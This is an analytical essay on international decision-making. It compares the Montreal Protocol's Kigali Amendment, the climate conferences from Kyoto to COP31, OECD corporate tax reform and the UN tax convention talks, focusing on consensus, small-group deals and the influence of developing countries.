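Many companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year. That October, after seven years of negotiations, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFC use. The Kigali Amendment divides the parties into four groups.

| Group | Baseline years | First limit | Final limit |
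|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut from 2019 | 85% cut from 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut from 2020 | 85% cut from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze from 2024 | 80% cut from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze from 2028 | 85% cut from 2047 |

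Each baseline also includes an allowance for HCFCs, equal to 65% of the country's HCFC baseline for developing countries and 15% for most developed ones. The larger allowance leaves room for growth, and a late baseline can reward a country for using more HFCs before its limit begins. The final cuts under Kigali are similar but not identical across countries.

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by October 2026, up from 169 in November 2025. Pakistan, which has one of the latest deadlines, ratified in October 2025. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets.

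The Fund pays for these cuts too. For example, it approved $21.7 million to help Brazil cut its HFC use to 12% below its baseline by 2032, as UNDP (2026) announced. A company that switched from HCFCs to HFCs with the Fund's help may be eligible for more money to replace the HFCs.

In November the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, down from $965 million for 2024–2026. Only $360 million of it is new money. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The new budget is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

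At the same meeting, the parties discussed HFC-23, an especially potent gas that some chemical plants release as a by-product. Emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements differ from those that governments report, so not every party's figures are reliable, even though membership is nearly universal. The parties encouraged voluntary data sharing and asked for more research, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

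### Would later deadlines and money have been enough?

Later deadlines, payments, trade restrictions and cheap substitutes all came within a few years of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A sceptic can argue that the deadlines and payments would have failed on their own. Without trade restrictions, a country outside the treaty could have taken over the customers of parties that stopped making CFCs. Staying out would have become more profitable as others complied, and the payment needed to bring that country in would have risen. The trade restrictions closed most of that market to it.

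Donors could also afford the payments because replacing CFCs turned out to be cheap. The United States had already banned them in non-essential aerosols in 1978, according to the OECD. A few large chemical companies dominated the industry, and some, such as DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The Fund has disbursed little more than $100 million a year on average. Donors would probably have refused to pay much more, judging by how far they fell short of the panel's estimate in 2026.

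Trade restrictions and substitutes were not enough by themselves either. The import ban took effect in January 1990, but India and China stayed out until the parties agreed on a fund. Both had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so the ban threatened them less than it did small importers. Without the fund, they might have kept supplying each other and the other countries outside the treaty.

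The dates give some support to each side. China joined a year after the London meeting, which suggests that the new terms mattered. India joined two years after the meeting, but also about six months before the export ban began. More than 30 other states, most of them small or poor, joined between October 1992 and July 1993, around the time of the ban. Money was probably the deciding factor for large countries that could manage without trading with the treaty's members. Small countries that needed that trade probably joined to keep it. The dates don't show how much India and China cared about their new voting power, because the London meeting gave them both the votes and the money.

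Kigali offers a partial test because its ban on HFC trade with non-parties starts only in 2033, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). Most parties ratified long before the ban could have hurt them. But they knew it was coming, and developing countries do not have to cut below their baselines until 2029 at the earliest. Climate treaties are a harder test because they also set different duties for rich and poor countries but have no comparable trade ban, and fossil fuels have no equally cheap substitute.

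## Climate agreements: two lists of countries, a small-group deal and a universal one

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and nearly every state has joined it. Its aim is to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but it sets no binding emissions cuts. Its parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP.

The convention rests on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every country has a duty to protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead, because they caused most of the problem and can better afford to solve it. These two reasons can conflict when a country grows rich quickly, because it can soon afford to cut its emissions even though it caused little of the past damage.

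Negotiators put the principle into practice with a list, Annex I, of industrialised countries and formerly communist states that were moving to a market economy. All other countries had lighter duties, such as reporting on their emissions. Unlike the ozone treaty, Annex I had no numerical test, so a country did not join the list automatically when its income or emissions rose. Malta joined at its own request in 2009, after entering the EU, but South Korea and Singapore never joined.

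### Kyoto: targets for one list

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for Annex I countries only. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), these countries agreed to bring their emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 5.2% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012, with a separate target for each country. Developing countries could join without a target, so most of the 190 parties Kyoto had by 2009 did not have to cut their emissions.

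In July 1997, before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any protocol that required new cuts from developed countries but set no specific commitments for developing countries in the same period. The resolution also opposed any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy. It was not binding, but the United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so Kyoto had almost no chance there. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001.

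The senators were worried about competition from countries without targets, and those countries' emissions were growing fast. Annex I countries produced about two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from burning fuel in 1990, but less than half by 2010. Because the United States had stayed out, countries with binding targets accounted for only about a quarter of all greenhouse gas emissions by then. A second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, covered roughly 15%, since Japan, Russia and Canada did not take part. Developing countries replied that they still emitted far less per person and had contributed much less to past emissions. Both sides had their facts right but disagreed about which facts should determine who pays.

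In *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, Falkner (2015) argues that the climate talks favoured input over output legitimacy from the start. They had nearly universal membership, decisions by consensus and a principle of fairness between rich and poor countries, but did little to reduce emissions.

### Copenhagen: a deal among about 30 countries

Governments planned to agree at the 2009 Copenhagen conference on what would follow Kyoto's first targets. Two years of talks had produced a draft of nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disagreements. About 115 leaders attended. In the first week, newspapers published a leaked draft by the Danish hosts. Many developing countries feared that it would replace the jointly negotiated drafts, which they insisted were the only acceptable basis for the talks.

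On the last two days of the Copenhagen conference, leaders from 25 to 30 countries (counts vary) negotiated separately. The group included the largest economies and representatives of regional groups, such as Grenada for the small island states and Lesotho for the least developed countries. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the hardest points among themselves. President Obama then announced the deal to journalists before most delegations had seen it. Khor (2009) reports in *Copenhagen ends by only “noting” an Accord after much wrangling* that even some leaders from the larger group had not seen the final draft.

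Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister and conference chair, presented this Copenhagen Accord to all the parties at 3 a.m. on 19 December and gave them an hour to read it. Venezuela's delegate banged her nameplate on the table until she was allowed to speak. Tuvalu, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also objected strongly. They complained that nobody had authorised the small group to negotiate for them, and Bolivia argued that "countries not consulted are not represented".

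They also disliked the content, so better procedure alone might not have satisfied them. Cuba and Sudan considered the goal of limiting warming to 2°C far too weak. Cuba also objected that developed countries had no binding cuts to make, and Tuvalu objected that the Accord did not guarantee that the Kyoto Protocol would survive.

Most developing countries that spoke wanted to adopt the Accord. Grenada, speaking for the small island states, called the process legitimate. The president of the Maldives, which is about as vulnerable to rising seas as Tuvalu, pleaded with delegates not to abandon the document. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin concluded that the vast majority of countries found the process representative enough. Yet according to Khor, China and India did not urge others to adopt the Accord, although they had helped write it.

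*How France Delivered COP21* (Tørstad, 2026) gives a less favourable picture. In an analysis of government statements, negative assessments of Copenhagen's procedures outnumbered positive ones by nearly four to one. A government can criticise how others made a deal and still prefer it to no deal, so this does not necessarily contradict the Bulletin.

### What "taking note" meant

A handful of objectors could block the Accord's adoption because the parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule and so decide by consensus. Papua New Guinea had proposed a two-thirds majority at the start of the conference, but others refused. During the final session, Britain and Slovenia suggested adopting the Accord and recording the names of the countries that opposed it, but that failed too. After more than seven hours, the conference agreed to "take note" of the Accord.

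Khor explains that in UN language, a meeting that "takes note" of a document neither approves nor rejects it. The Accord therefore created no obligation for the convention's parties. The Accord also promised a fund and other bodies, but it was unclear who had the authority to set them up.

Although the conference did not adopt the small group's text, it let countries register their support for it. Within a year most of the world's countries, more than 140, had done so, and more than 80 had submitted emission targets or other plans, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010).

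### Cancún: much the same deal, adopted

In December 2010, the parties met in Cancún, Mexico, and adopted decisions that followed the Accord closely.

| | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Cancún Agreements, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Each country lists its own target or actions | The same pledges, now part of the UN process |
| Money | $30 billion for 2010–2012, a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020 and a promised fund | Both sums confirmed and the Green Climate Fund established |
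| Technology | A promised mechanism | A committee and a centre to run it |
| Adaptation | A promise of support | A framework for planning and cooperation |
| Status | Noted | Adopted over Bolivia's objection |

The process was more open than in Copenhagen. The Mexican hosts told delegates every day that there was no secret Mexican text. They held regular public updates and let any country join the informal meetings. They also asked pairs of ministers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead talks on the main disputes.

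On the last night only Bolivia objected, saying there was no consensus. The presiding Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, replied that "consensus does not mean that one country has the right of veto" and declared the decisions adopted. Other delegations gave her a standing ovation. Third World Network (2010) reported that Norway considered Bolivia's concerns widely shared but thought later talks could address them.

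### How much did the procedure matter?

For *The management of multilateral negotiations*, Monheim (2015) interviewed 55 negotiators, officials and observers about the two conferences. Of these, 97% described Copenhagen as exclusive and 87% described Cancún as inclusive. Monheim argues that the way the hosts managed the talks was a major reason for the different outcomes, because neither the balance of power nor countries' interests changed much within a year.

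This is fairly good evidence that delegates experienced the two conferences differently, but weaker evidence that the procedure caused the result. The interviewees knew how each conference had ended, and people tend to remember the process behind a success more favorably. Global Policy's *Book review* of Monheim's longer study notes that the two hosts used many similar techniques but delegates reacted very differently.

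Expectations were also lower, and fewer leaders came. Governments feared that a second failure would push climate talks out of the UN and into meetings of powerful countries, and small countries had the most to lose from that. The Accord gave governments a draft to build on, and most of them already supported it. The Danish government had also been divided, and its prime minister had little experience of such negotiations. A more skilful host might have won acceptance for the same small-group deal.

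The chair's ruling also made a difference. Rasmussen accepted that a few objectors could block adoption, while Espinosa overruled Bolivia's objection. She could probably do so because she had earned the delegates' trust and no other country objected. If so, the open procedure helped by making it acceptable to override the last objector. It had much less effect on the agreement's substance, since countries' emission pledges were still voluntary.

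### Paris: each country sets its own contribution

The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this approach to almost every country. Each party must submit a "nationally determined contribution", a plan for limiting its own emissions, and renew it every five years with a plan that should go further than the last. Governments have a legal duty to submit plans and report on progress, but not to meet their targets. Developed countries are still expected to lead and to provide money, but the agreement does not use Annex I to decide who has to act.

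This made the agreement much broader, because China, India and other large developing countries now had to present plans alongside the countries that Kyoto had covered. The United States could join without the Senate's approval because the government regarded its target as non-binding. It has since left twice, most recently in January 2026.

The effect on depth is harder to judge. A government can submit a plan that only describes what it would have done anyway, and nobody can reject it as too weak. Regular reviews may embarrass governments into doing more, but governments face no penalty if they don't. Paris therefore has separate limits without the bargaining and punishment that made them work in Gilligan's model. By 2026, UNEP considered it unavoidable that warming would exceed 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the agreement's two temperature goals, according to European Parliament Research's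 *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Even so, emissions might have been higher without Paris.

The French hosts had studied Copenhagen's mistakes. They met every delegation repeatedly, mostly to listen, and circulated a new draft each morning, according to Tørstad. Negotiating groups chose their own representatives for the smaller meetings. Delegates later said they could recognise their own wording in the final text. This approach probably helped, but the treaty was also unusually easy to accept because it let every government choose its own target.

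Small-group diplomacy also contributed. The United States and China announced a joint agreement on emissions in November 2014, after nine months of private talks. They did not ask other countries to adopt it unchanged, which may be why it caused much less resentment than the Copenhagen Accord.

### The case for small climate forums

The slow UN talks had already led many writers to propose a smaller forum. Moisés Naím, a Venezuelan writer, suggested bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect. For climate change, he put that number at about 20 countries, which would account for 75–80% of emissions. David Victor, an American political scientist, saw practical benefits in building agreements around the core interests of a few countries. Others proposed groups of eight or four, or just the United States and China.

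Falkner examines three benefits that supporters claim for small groups. One is that bargaining is easier, because fewer governments have fewer interests to reconcile and leaders can speak more frankly in private. The last day in Copenhagen partly supports this, since a few leaders produced a text within hours after two weeks of deadlock. But they did so by leaving out the hardest question, how to divide the cuts between them. Governments that resist costly cuts at the UN will also resist them in a smaller group.

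A club could leave those governments out, but then it would cover fewer emissions. Supporters often cite the early GATT, but Falkner considers the comparison misleading because GATT members gained from trade fairly soon, whereas climate talks mostly distribute costs.

Supporters also hope to reserve some benefits for members. Outsiders benefit from a stable climate too, but a club can share technology or finance only among its members, or tax imports from outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that a tariff of about 2% on everything outsiders sell to members could make joining worthwhile. Falkner doubts that the major emitters would agree to such a treaty, and expects outsiders to challenge the tariffs instead of joining. When the EU tried to include foreign airlines in its carbon market, the United States, China and India opposed the plan.

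Clubs without penalties have not done well either. The United States and a few partners set up the Asia-Pacific Partnership to share clean technology, but it closed after five years with little visible effect on emissions. Falkner concludes that benefits reserved for members can help countries that already want to act, but will not win over a reluctant major power.

The last claim is that a small forum would reflect the distribution of power and so keep the major powers committed to the UN process. Robyn Eckersley, a political theorist, proposed a Climate Council of 8 to 23 members, drawn from "the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable" countries. The council would negotiate a deal and submit it to all parties to the convention for approval.

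Falkner sees two difficulties with the council. First, giving seats to vulnerable countries makes it fairer but also brings the UN's main disagreement into the council. Second, large emitters mostly want the freedom to set their own targets, which the UN process can give them without a council. The Paris Agreement gave them that freedom shortly after he wrote this.

### Justice objections and replies

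Many developing countries object that a club of large emitters would let those who caused the damage decide how much to repair, and would exclude those who suffer most. A low-lying island state has little to bargain with except its place in a universal forum. Moving the talks to a club could also let large emitters avoid the principle of differentiated responsibilities, since a club would not have to adopt it. The Asia-Pacific Partnership added to this suspicion because critics saw it as an alternative to Kyoto for governments that did not want binding targets.

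Supporters reply that large emitters have to make most of the cuts in any forum, and that vulnerable countries lose most from delay. The Maldives' president made a similar argument in Copenhagen, warning that the world had only about seven years to act. Small states can also send representatives, as they did there.

This reply is fairly strong if the small group only prepares a proposal that the other countries can change, but much weaker if they get an hour to accept or reject a finished text. Grenada's presence in the small group did not satisfy Tuvalu, although both belonged to the same alliance of island states. Consensus in a universal forum also protects oil exporters, who can block a decision just as vulnerable countries can.

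### Antalya: no overall agreement

That power was central to COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. The conference ran two days late, to 22 November 2026, and was the first since Copenhagen to end without an overall political agreement. European Parliament Research reports that Saudi Arabia, other oil exporters and Russia blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the proposed "Antalya pact". The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries then rejected the text because it left out the "transition away" from fossil fuels that governments had agreed on at COP28 in 2023.

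The two sides disagree about who caused the failure. European Parliament Research counts more than 130 parties that refused to adopt the pact. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. Citing unnamed sources, they report that groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand to include a plan for leaving fossil fuels. The convention has fewer than 200 parties, so these numbers are hard to reconcile, though some countries may not share their group's position. Both accounts come from organizations with a stake in the dispute, the EU's own parliament and a network that campaigns for developing countries.

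Countries also clashed over money. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, including the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. Chaparro-Hernandez (2026), in *COP31 failed in Antalya. Nairobi is where we can start fixing it*, blames the collapse mainly on missing finance. But Chatterjee and Kung say many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weak finance terms, so finance alone probably did not cause the collapse.

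The process also drew complaints. Several developing-country groups reportedly had no consultations with the hosts during the last days. But a more open process would probably not have produced agreement, because each side rejected wording that the other required. The chair also could not have repeated Espinosa's ruling, since neither side was a lone objector.

Countries still agreed on 36 agenda items at the talks, by the hosts' count, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The collapse has led to more calls to reform decision-making by consensus, but under present practice that reform would itself need consensus.

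Some governments made progress outside the formal talks. A growing coalition supports national and global plans for moving away from fossil fuels, and about 80 countries signed a pledge that electricity should provide 35% of the energy that consumers use by 2035. The pledge is voluntary and does not require the electricity to be clean. The EU, which wanted a stronger commitment from all countries, signed the pledge five days before the conference ended without one.

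## Tax rules made at the OECD: what a widened club offered poorer countries

Nearly every country took part in the climate talks from the start, but a club of mostly rich states wrote the corporate tax rules and let other countries into the meetings decades later.

Countries disagree about which of them may tax a multinational company's profit. A company can have customers in one country, factories in another and its headquarters in a third. All three might want to tax the same profit, so governments need rules for dividing it. Those rules also affect how easily the company can move its profit to wherever taxes are lowest.

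Suppose a multinational's subsidiary sells goods for €100 million in a country that taxes profit at 30%. Its costs are €60 million, so it pays €12 million in tax on a profit of €40 million. The group then transfers its trademark to an affiliate in a country with a 5% tax rate, and the affiliate charges the subsidiary €30 million a year to use it. The subsidiary now has a profit of €10 million and pays €3 million in tax, while the affiliate pays €1.5 million. The customers and staff have not moved, but the country of sale loses €9 million a year in tax and the group saves €7.5 million.

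Tax officials can challenge the fee under the arm's length principle, which requires affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would. But no unrelated company sells the right to use this trademark, so there is no market price to compare the fee with. Disputing it requires specialists that a small tax office may not have.

### How the OECD came to write the rules

Governments began working on common tax rules at the League of Nations in the 1920s. *Between revolution and rhetoric* (Christensen, 2024) describes a lasting tension between richer countries, whose companies invest abroad, and the poorer countries that receive the investment. The OECD later took over much of this work. It published a model tax treaty in 1963 and guidelines on the prices affiliated companies charge each other in 1995. Neither binds any state by itself, but governments copy the model into their treaties,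 and many non-members base their own laws on the guidelines.

After the 2008 financial crisis, tax avoidance by large companies became front-page news. In 2013 the OECD stepped up its work against "base erosion and profit shifting", with the G20's support, and two years later governments agreed on 15 measures. Several developing countries could attend the meetings as observers from January 2015, when many drafts were well advanced.

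The OECD and the G20 then set up the Inclusive Framework, which opened the negotiations to other countries and territories that committed to the project's minimum standards. One of these standards requires the largest multinationals to report their income and taxes for each country. The Framework had 148 members by March 2026, and officially they all take part on an equal footing. But newcomers had to accept the existing standards before they could try to change them. According to an article published by the Tax Justice Network, latecomers are at a disadvantage because changing existing rules is harder than defending them.

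### The two parts of the 2021 deal

In October 2021, 136 of the Framework's 140 members agreed on a reform in two parts, which the OECD calls pillars. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join, as KPMG (2021) reported.

Pillar One would let countries tax part of the profit of the largest companies that sell there. The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) limited it to companies with revenue above €20 billion and profit above 10% of revenue. The countries where a company sells could together tax a quarter of its profit above that 10%. For example, if a company makes a profit of €10 billion on revenue of €50 billion, €5 billion of the profit is above the threshold, and these countries could tax €1.25 billion. A country with 1% of the sales could tax €12.5 million, which would bring in €3.75 million at a 30% rate.

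In return, countries had to accept binding settlement of disputes and abolish any digital services taxes, which several had imposed on large internet companies. A government with such a tax would give up money it was already collecting for a share of a future pool.

Pillar Two is a minimum tax of 15% on groups with revenue above €750 million. Members do not have to adopt it, but they must accept its use by others. If a group pays less than 15% in some country, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A low-tax country that refuses to take part therefore leaves the money to other governments. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, this makes staying out less attractive.

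Developing countries also won a separate right to tax royalties, interest and some other payments to affiliates if the receiving country taxes them at less than 9%. They can charge the difference between that country's rate and 9%.

The table applies these rules to the earlier example. It assumes that the low-tax country collects the top-up itself, and it leaves out the allowance for staff and equipment.

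| Tax paid, € million | Country of sale | Low-tax country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profit shifted | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Profit shifted, old rules | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| With the 15% minimum | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| With the minimum and the tax on royalties | 4.2 | 3.3 | 7.5 |

With the minimum tax, the group saves €4.5 million by shifting profit, down from €7.5 million. But the country of sale gets none of the top-up, and the tax on royalties returns only €1.2 million of the €9 million the country lost. The country would gain more if the smaller saving persuaded companies to stop shifting profit, though in this example the group would still save money by doing it.

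### What became of the deal

Governments planned to put Pillar One into effect in 2023 through a new treaty. In July 2024 the OECD (2024) reported "near full consensus" on the text, but members still disagreed about a simpler way to price routine marketing and distribution, meant especially for countries with small tax offices. Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026) reports that the talks then stalled. By May 2026 the G7 group of large advanced economies hoped only for a "shared understanding" of the problem by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026).

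The minimum tax got further. By March 2026, 65 jurisdictions, including all EU members, had chosen to adopt it, according to the OECD's *Keynote address to EU Tax Symposium* (2026).

The United States had supported the deal under President Biden, but on 20 January 2025 President Trump declared in a memorandum that it had "no force or effect in the United States". The White House's *The Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025) objects that other countries could tax American income and retaliate against American companies. Bangkok Post's *Trump effectively pulls US out of global corporate tax deal* explains that the United States had its own minimum tax on foreign profits, then roughly 10%, so countries using the 15% rate might charge American companies the difference.

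In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company. On 5 January 2026 the Inclusive Framework accepted an arrangement to carry this out, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). These groups still owe domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026), but other countries can no longer collect the top-up when the low-tax country does not. If the group in the example were American and the low-tax country had no top-up tax, only the American minimum tax would apply to the shifted profit.

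The OECD denies that the arrangement exempts any multinational from minimum taxation, because it considers the American system robust. It also promises a review by 2029. The 2021 text already said that members would consider how the American tax could operate alongside the new one. But the two taxes are not equivalent, because the American one pools profits from different countries and the 15% minimum applies to each country separately. Under the American tax, high taxes in one country can therefore offset low taxes in another.

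Seven rich countries settled the principle of the arrangement, and the rest of the Framework's members agreed by consensus about half a year later. Daniel Witt, who heads the International Tax and Investment Center in Washington, finds it hard to imagine the UN negotiating such an arrangement, and in Bloomberg Government's *OECD, UN Should Align on Pro-Growth International Tax Reforms* (2026) he presents this as an advantage of having two forums. A poorer country could reasonably conclude the opposite, because the minimum tax put pressure on small low-tax countries to take part while the largest economy negotiated an exemption.

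### Membership and influence

Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina (2020), in *At the Table, Off the Menu*, studied how lower-income countries took part in the Framework. They interviewed 48 negotiators, officials and others in 2019 and 2020, and examined policy documents and attendance records. They compared seven decisions at the OECD with one at the UN's tax committee.

The Framework's growth had barely changed how many lower-income countries attended the technical meetings where delegates do most of the practical work. Countries outside the OECD made up almost three-quarters of the members but less than a quarter of the attendees. Those that were also outside the G20 made up two-thirds of the members and 11% of the attendees.

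Christensen and colleagues found that most members were fairly silent. Regular trips to Paris were expensive, the work moved fast, and delegates could not count on timely translations. One official described reading a document on the plane and still having to run a department back home during the meeting.

Many governments had also joined with no intention of influencing the rules. Some wanted technical help or prestige, and others joined under pressure from the EU. Their silence therefore does not always mean that others shut them out. But their membership is weak evidence that they accepted the rules, especially if they joined under pressure.

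The researchers looked at decisions described as successes for developing countries, and one of these claims did not hold up. A mining company can shift profit abroad by selling ore cheaply to an affiliate, and several Latin American countries and Zambia countered this by basing the tax on publicly quoted prices. The OECD included parts of this method in its guidelines, but interviewees mostly credited Argentina and other large emerging economies. Lower-income countries arrived late in the talks, and the final version lost the simplicity that would have helped them most.

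African countries had more success in 2018, in a dispute over how much profit belongs to a company's foreign branch. The OECD's preferred method can leave less profit for the branch's host country to tax. Others had repeatedly overlooked African delegates' objections. When the working party was about to approve new guidance, the delegates jointly withheld consensus. They won a sentence making clear that the guidance did not extend the method to countries that had not adopted it. A smaller developed country had raised the same objection earlier but gave up because it felt outnumbered. The African delegates had prepared common positions through the African Tax Administration Forum, an organisation of tax authorities. A few regular attendees could speak for its 38 members.

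The G24, a group of developing countries, tried to influence the talks on digital companies at an earlier stage by proposing that a country could tax a company that did enough digital business there, even without an office. The OECD's compromise left out the proposal's main technical features. But OECD staff began to consult the group before circulating papers, and one official credited developing countries with the simpler pricing method for marketing and distribution, which members still could not agree on in 2024.

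These cases show that poorer countries can have some influence without large markets, if they have respected experts and prepare a joint position. Consensus helped the African delegates because they wanted to limit a rule, but it is less useful to countries that want a new rule, which any other member can block. The study cannot show how often poorer countries fail, because it selected claimed successes, and its interviews took place before the 2021 deal.

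### Did the rules raise money?

In 2023, when developing countries won a vote to start tax talks at the UN, the OECD defended its "proven track record". Critics called it a "rich countries' club", according to ICIJ's *Wealthy countries push back as UN moves ahead with global tax plan*. The OECD has decades of experience with complicated rules, which few governments could replace quickly. But much of that expertise is in applying the existing rules, which differs from knowing what would suit a small tax office.

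The evidence that it achieved results is weaker. The OECD's *Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) forecast that Pillar One would reallocate the right to tax more than $125 billion of profit a year. None of that has happened, because the treaty never took effect. The paper also estimated that the minimum tax would raise about $150 billion a year worldwide, but that estimate predates the exemption for American groups and does not show how much would go to poorer countries.

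The OECD reports that developing countries have collected more than $2.4 billion since 2015, or a little over $200 million a year, through Tax Inspectors Without Borders, a programme it runs with the UN Development Programme. The money is useful to poor countries, but it is better evidence for technical help than for the OECD's rules, since the UN could offer such help too.

Many countries have put at least some of the rules into law. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) assessed 142 jurisdictions on the standard for company reports. It covers their laws, how they exchange the reports, and whether they keep the reports confidential and use them properly, but not how much extra tax they collect.

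*Global Rules, Local Realities* (Hearson, Heitmüller and Dierich, 2026) addresses that question more directly, drawing together studies of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, Uganda and Zambia. Some of these countries used international standards to raise significant revenue, but the gains were uneven, often slow and hard to attribute to the standards. Precise figures are often missing because nobody collects the data systematically. The standards worked best as part of broader improvements in tax laws, administration and dispute handling. Countries with the weakest tax offices find these improvements hardest to make.

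Most of the governments nevertheless stayed close to the OECD's model, even where a simpler approach might have suited them better. They worried about investment, and adopting one standard often led to adopting the next. Widespread adoption may only reflect that doing something different looked riskier, so it does not show that the rules work well for poorer countries.

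## The UN tax convention: what changes when every state can negotiate

African governments joined the OECD's tax talks late and on terms others had already set. In 2022 they turned to the UN, where every member state could take part from the start. Many of them badly need revenue. The UN Economic Commission for Africa reports that taxes in 38 African economies averaged 16.1% of GDP in 2023. Twenty of the 38 collected less than 15%, which the commission treats as the minimum for running a basic state. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) cites an estimate that tax abuse costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to about half of their public health budgets. Richer countries lose $433 billion, but that equals 9% of theirs.

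### Three resolutions

Nigeria introduced the first resolution on behalf of the African Group, a bloc of 54 states. The resolution committed UN members to start discussing how to make tax cooperation more inclusive and effective, and raised the possibility of a new agreement negotiated at the UN. The United States tried to delete the reference to a new agreement (United Nations, *United States: amendment to draft resolution*, 2022), but a majority kept it. Members then approved the text by consensus, according to the Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *Governments Approve Proposal for International Tax Cooperation at United Nations* (2022).

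The consensus ended a year later, when the African Group proposed a legally binding framework convention. Britain wanted to remove the word "convention" and leave only a "framework" for cooperation. The General Assembly's economic committee, in which every UN member has a vote, rejected this by 107 votes to 55, with 16 abstentions. The United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation* summarises the debate. Nigeria said the British amendment would deny developing countries a voice, and South Africa blamed "rich country clubs" for monopolising tax rules. The United States objected that UN talks would duplicate and undermine the OECD deal.

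The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions. The final totals come from the UN General Assembly's *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations* (2023) and its 2024 record of the same title.

| Resolution | Committee vote | Assembly vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77/244 (2022) | Consensus | Adopted 30 December | Begin discussions |
| 78/230 (2023) | 125–48–9 | 111–46–10 | Draft terms of reference for a framework convention |
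| 79/235 (2024) | 125–9–46 | 119–9–43 | Adopt the terms of reference and start negotiating |

In 2024, more states opposed the terms of reference for the tax convention than opposed the resolution as a whole. The United Nations' *Macroeconomic policy questions* (2024) records that the committee first voted separately on the paragraph adopting the terms. The vote was 119 to 48, with 5 abstentions, and all 27 EU members voted against. Only nine states then voted against the whole resolution: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The other 39 opponents abstained. They had not accepted the mandate, but had apparently decided to tolerate the talks.

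Of the OECD's 38 members, Chile, Colombia and Mexico supported the final text, eight opposed it and 27 abstained. China, India and Russia voted in favour, along with nearly all of Africa and most of Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean.

### The committee and its voting rule

Resolution 79/235 created a negotiating committee open to all member states, with at least three sessions a year from 2025 to 2027 in New York, Nairobi or other UN locations. The committee has separate workstreams for the convention, a protocol on cross-border services, and a protocol on preventing and resolving tax disputes. The resolution calls these "early" protocols because the committee has to write them at the same time as the convention. In the ozone talks, by contrast, governments adopted the convention two years before the protocol.

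The Assembly left the decision-making rules to the committee, which met to settle them in February 2025. Switzerland had argued in 2023 that only consensus could produce rules that countries would widely apply, and that a majority would ignore some countries. The committee now aims for consensus but can decide by majority if consensus fails (IISD, *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations*, 2026).

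At the OECD, African delegates had used consensus to block the extension of a rule they disliked. At the UN, they and their allies have the votes, and the richer states now want a veto.

The majority still needs the other states to join. When the delegate leading the services talks reminded the others in August 2026 that they could vote, some European delegates asked for opt-outs that would let each country choose which provisions apply to which of its existing tax treaties. If they get this, the text may have much less effect, even if the majority votes it through.

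### The United States leaves and others stay

The United States withdrew from the talks at the February 2025 session, saying that it intended to reject and oppose their outcome. Bajpai reports that it objected to the move away from consensus. This cannot be the only reason, because two weeks earlier President Trump had renounced the OECD deal, which came from a forum that works by consensus. The administration seems to have objected at least as much to other countries taxing American companies.

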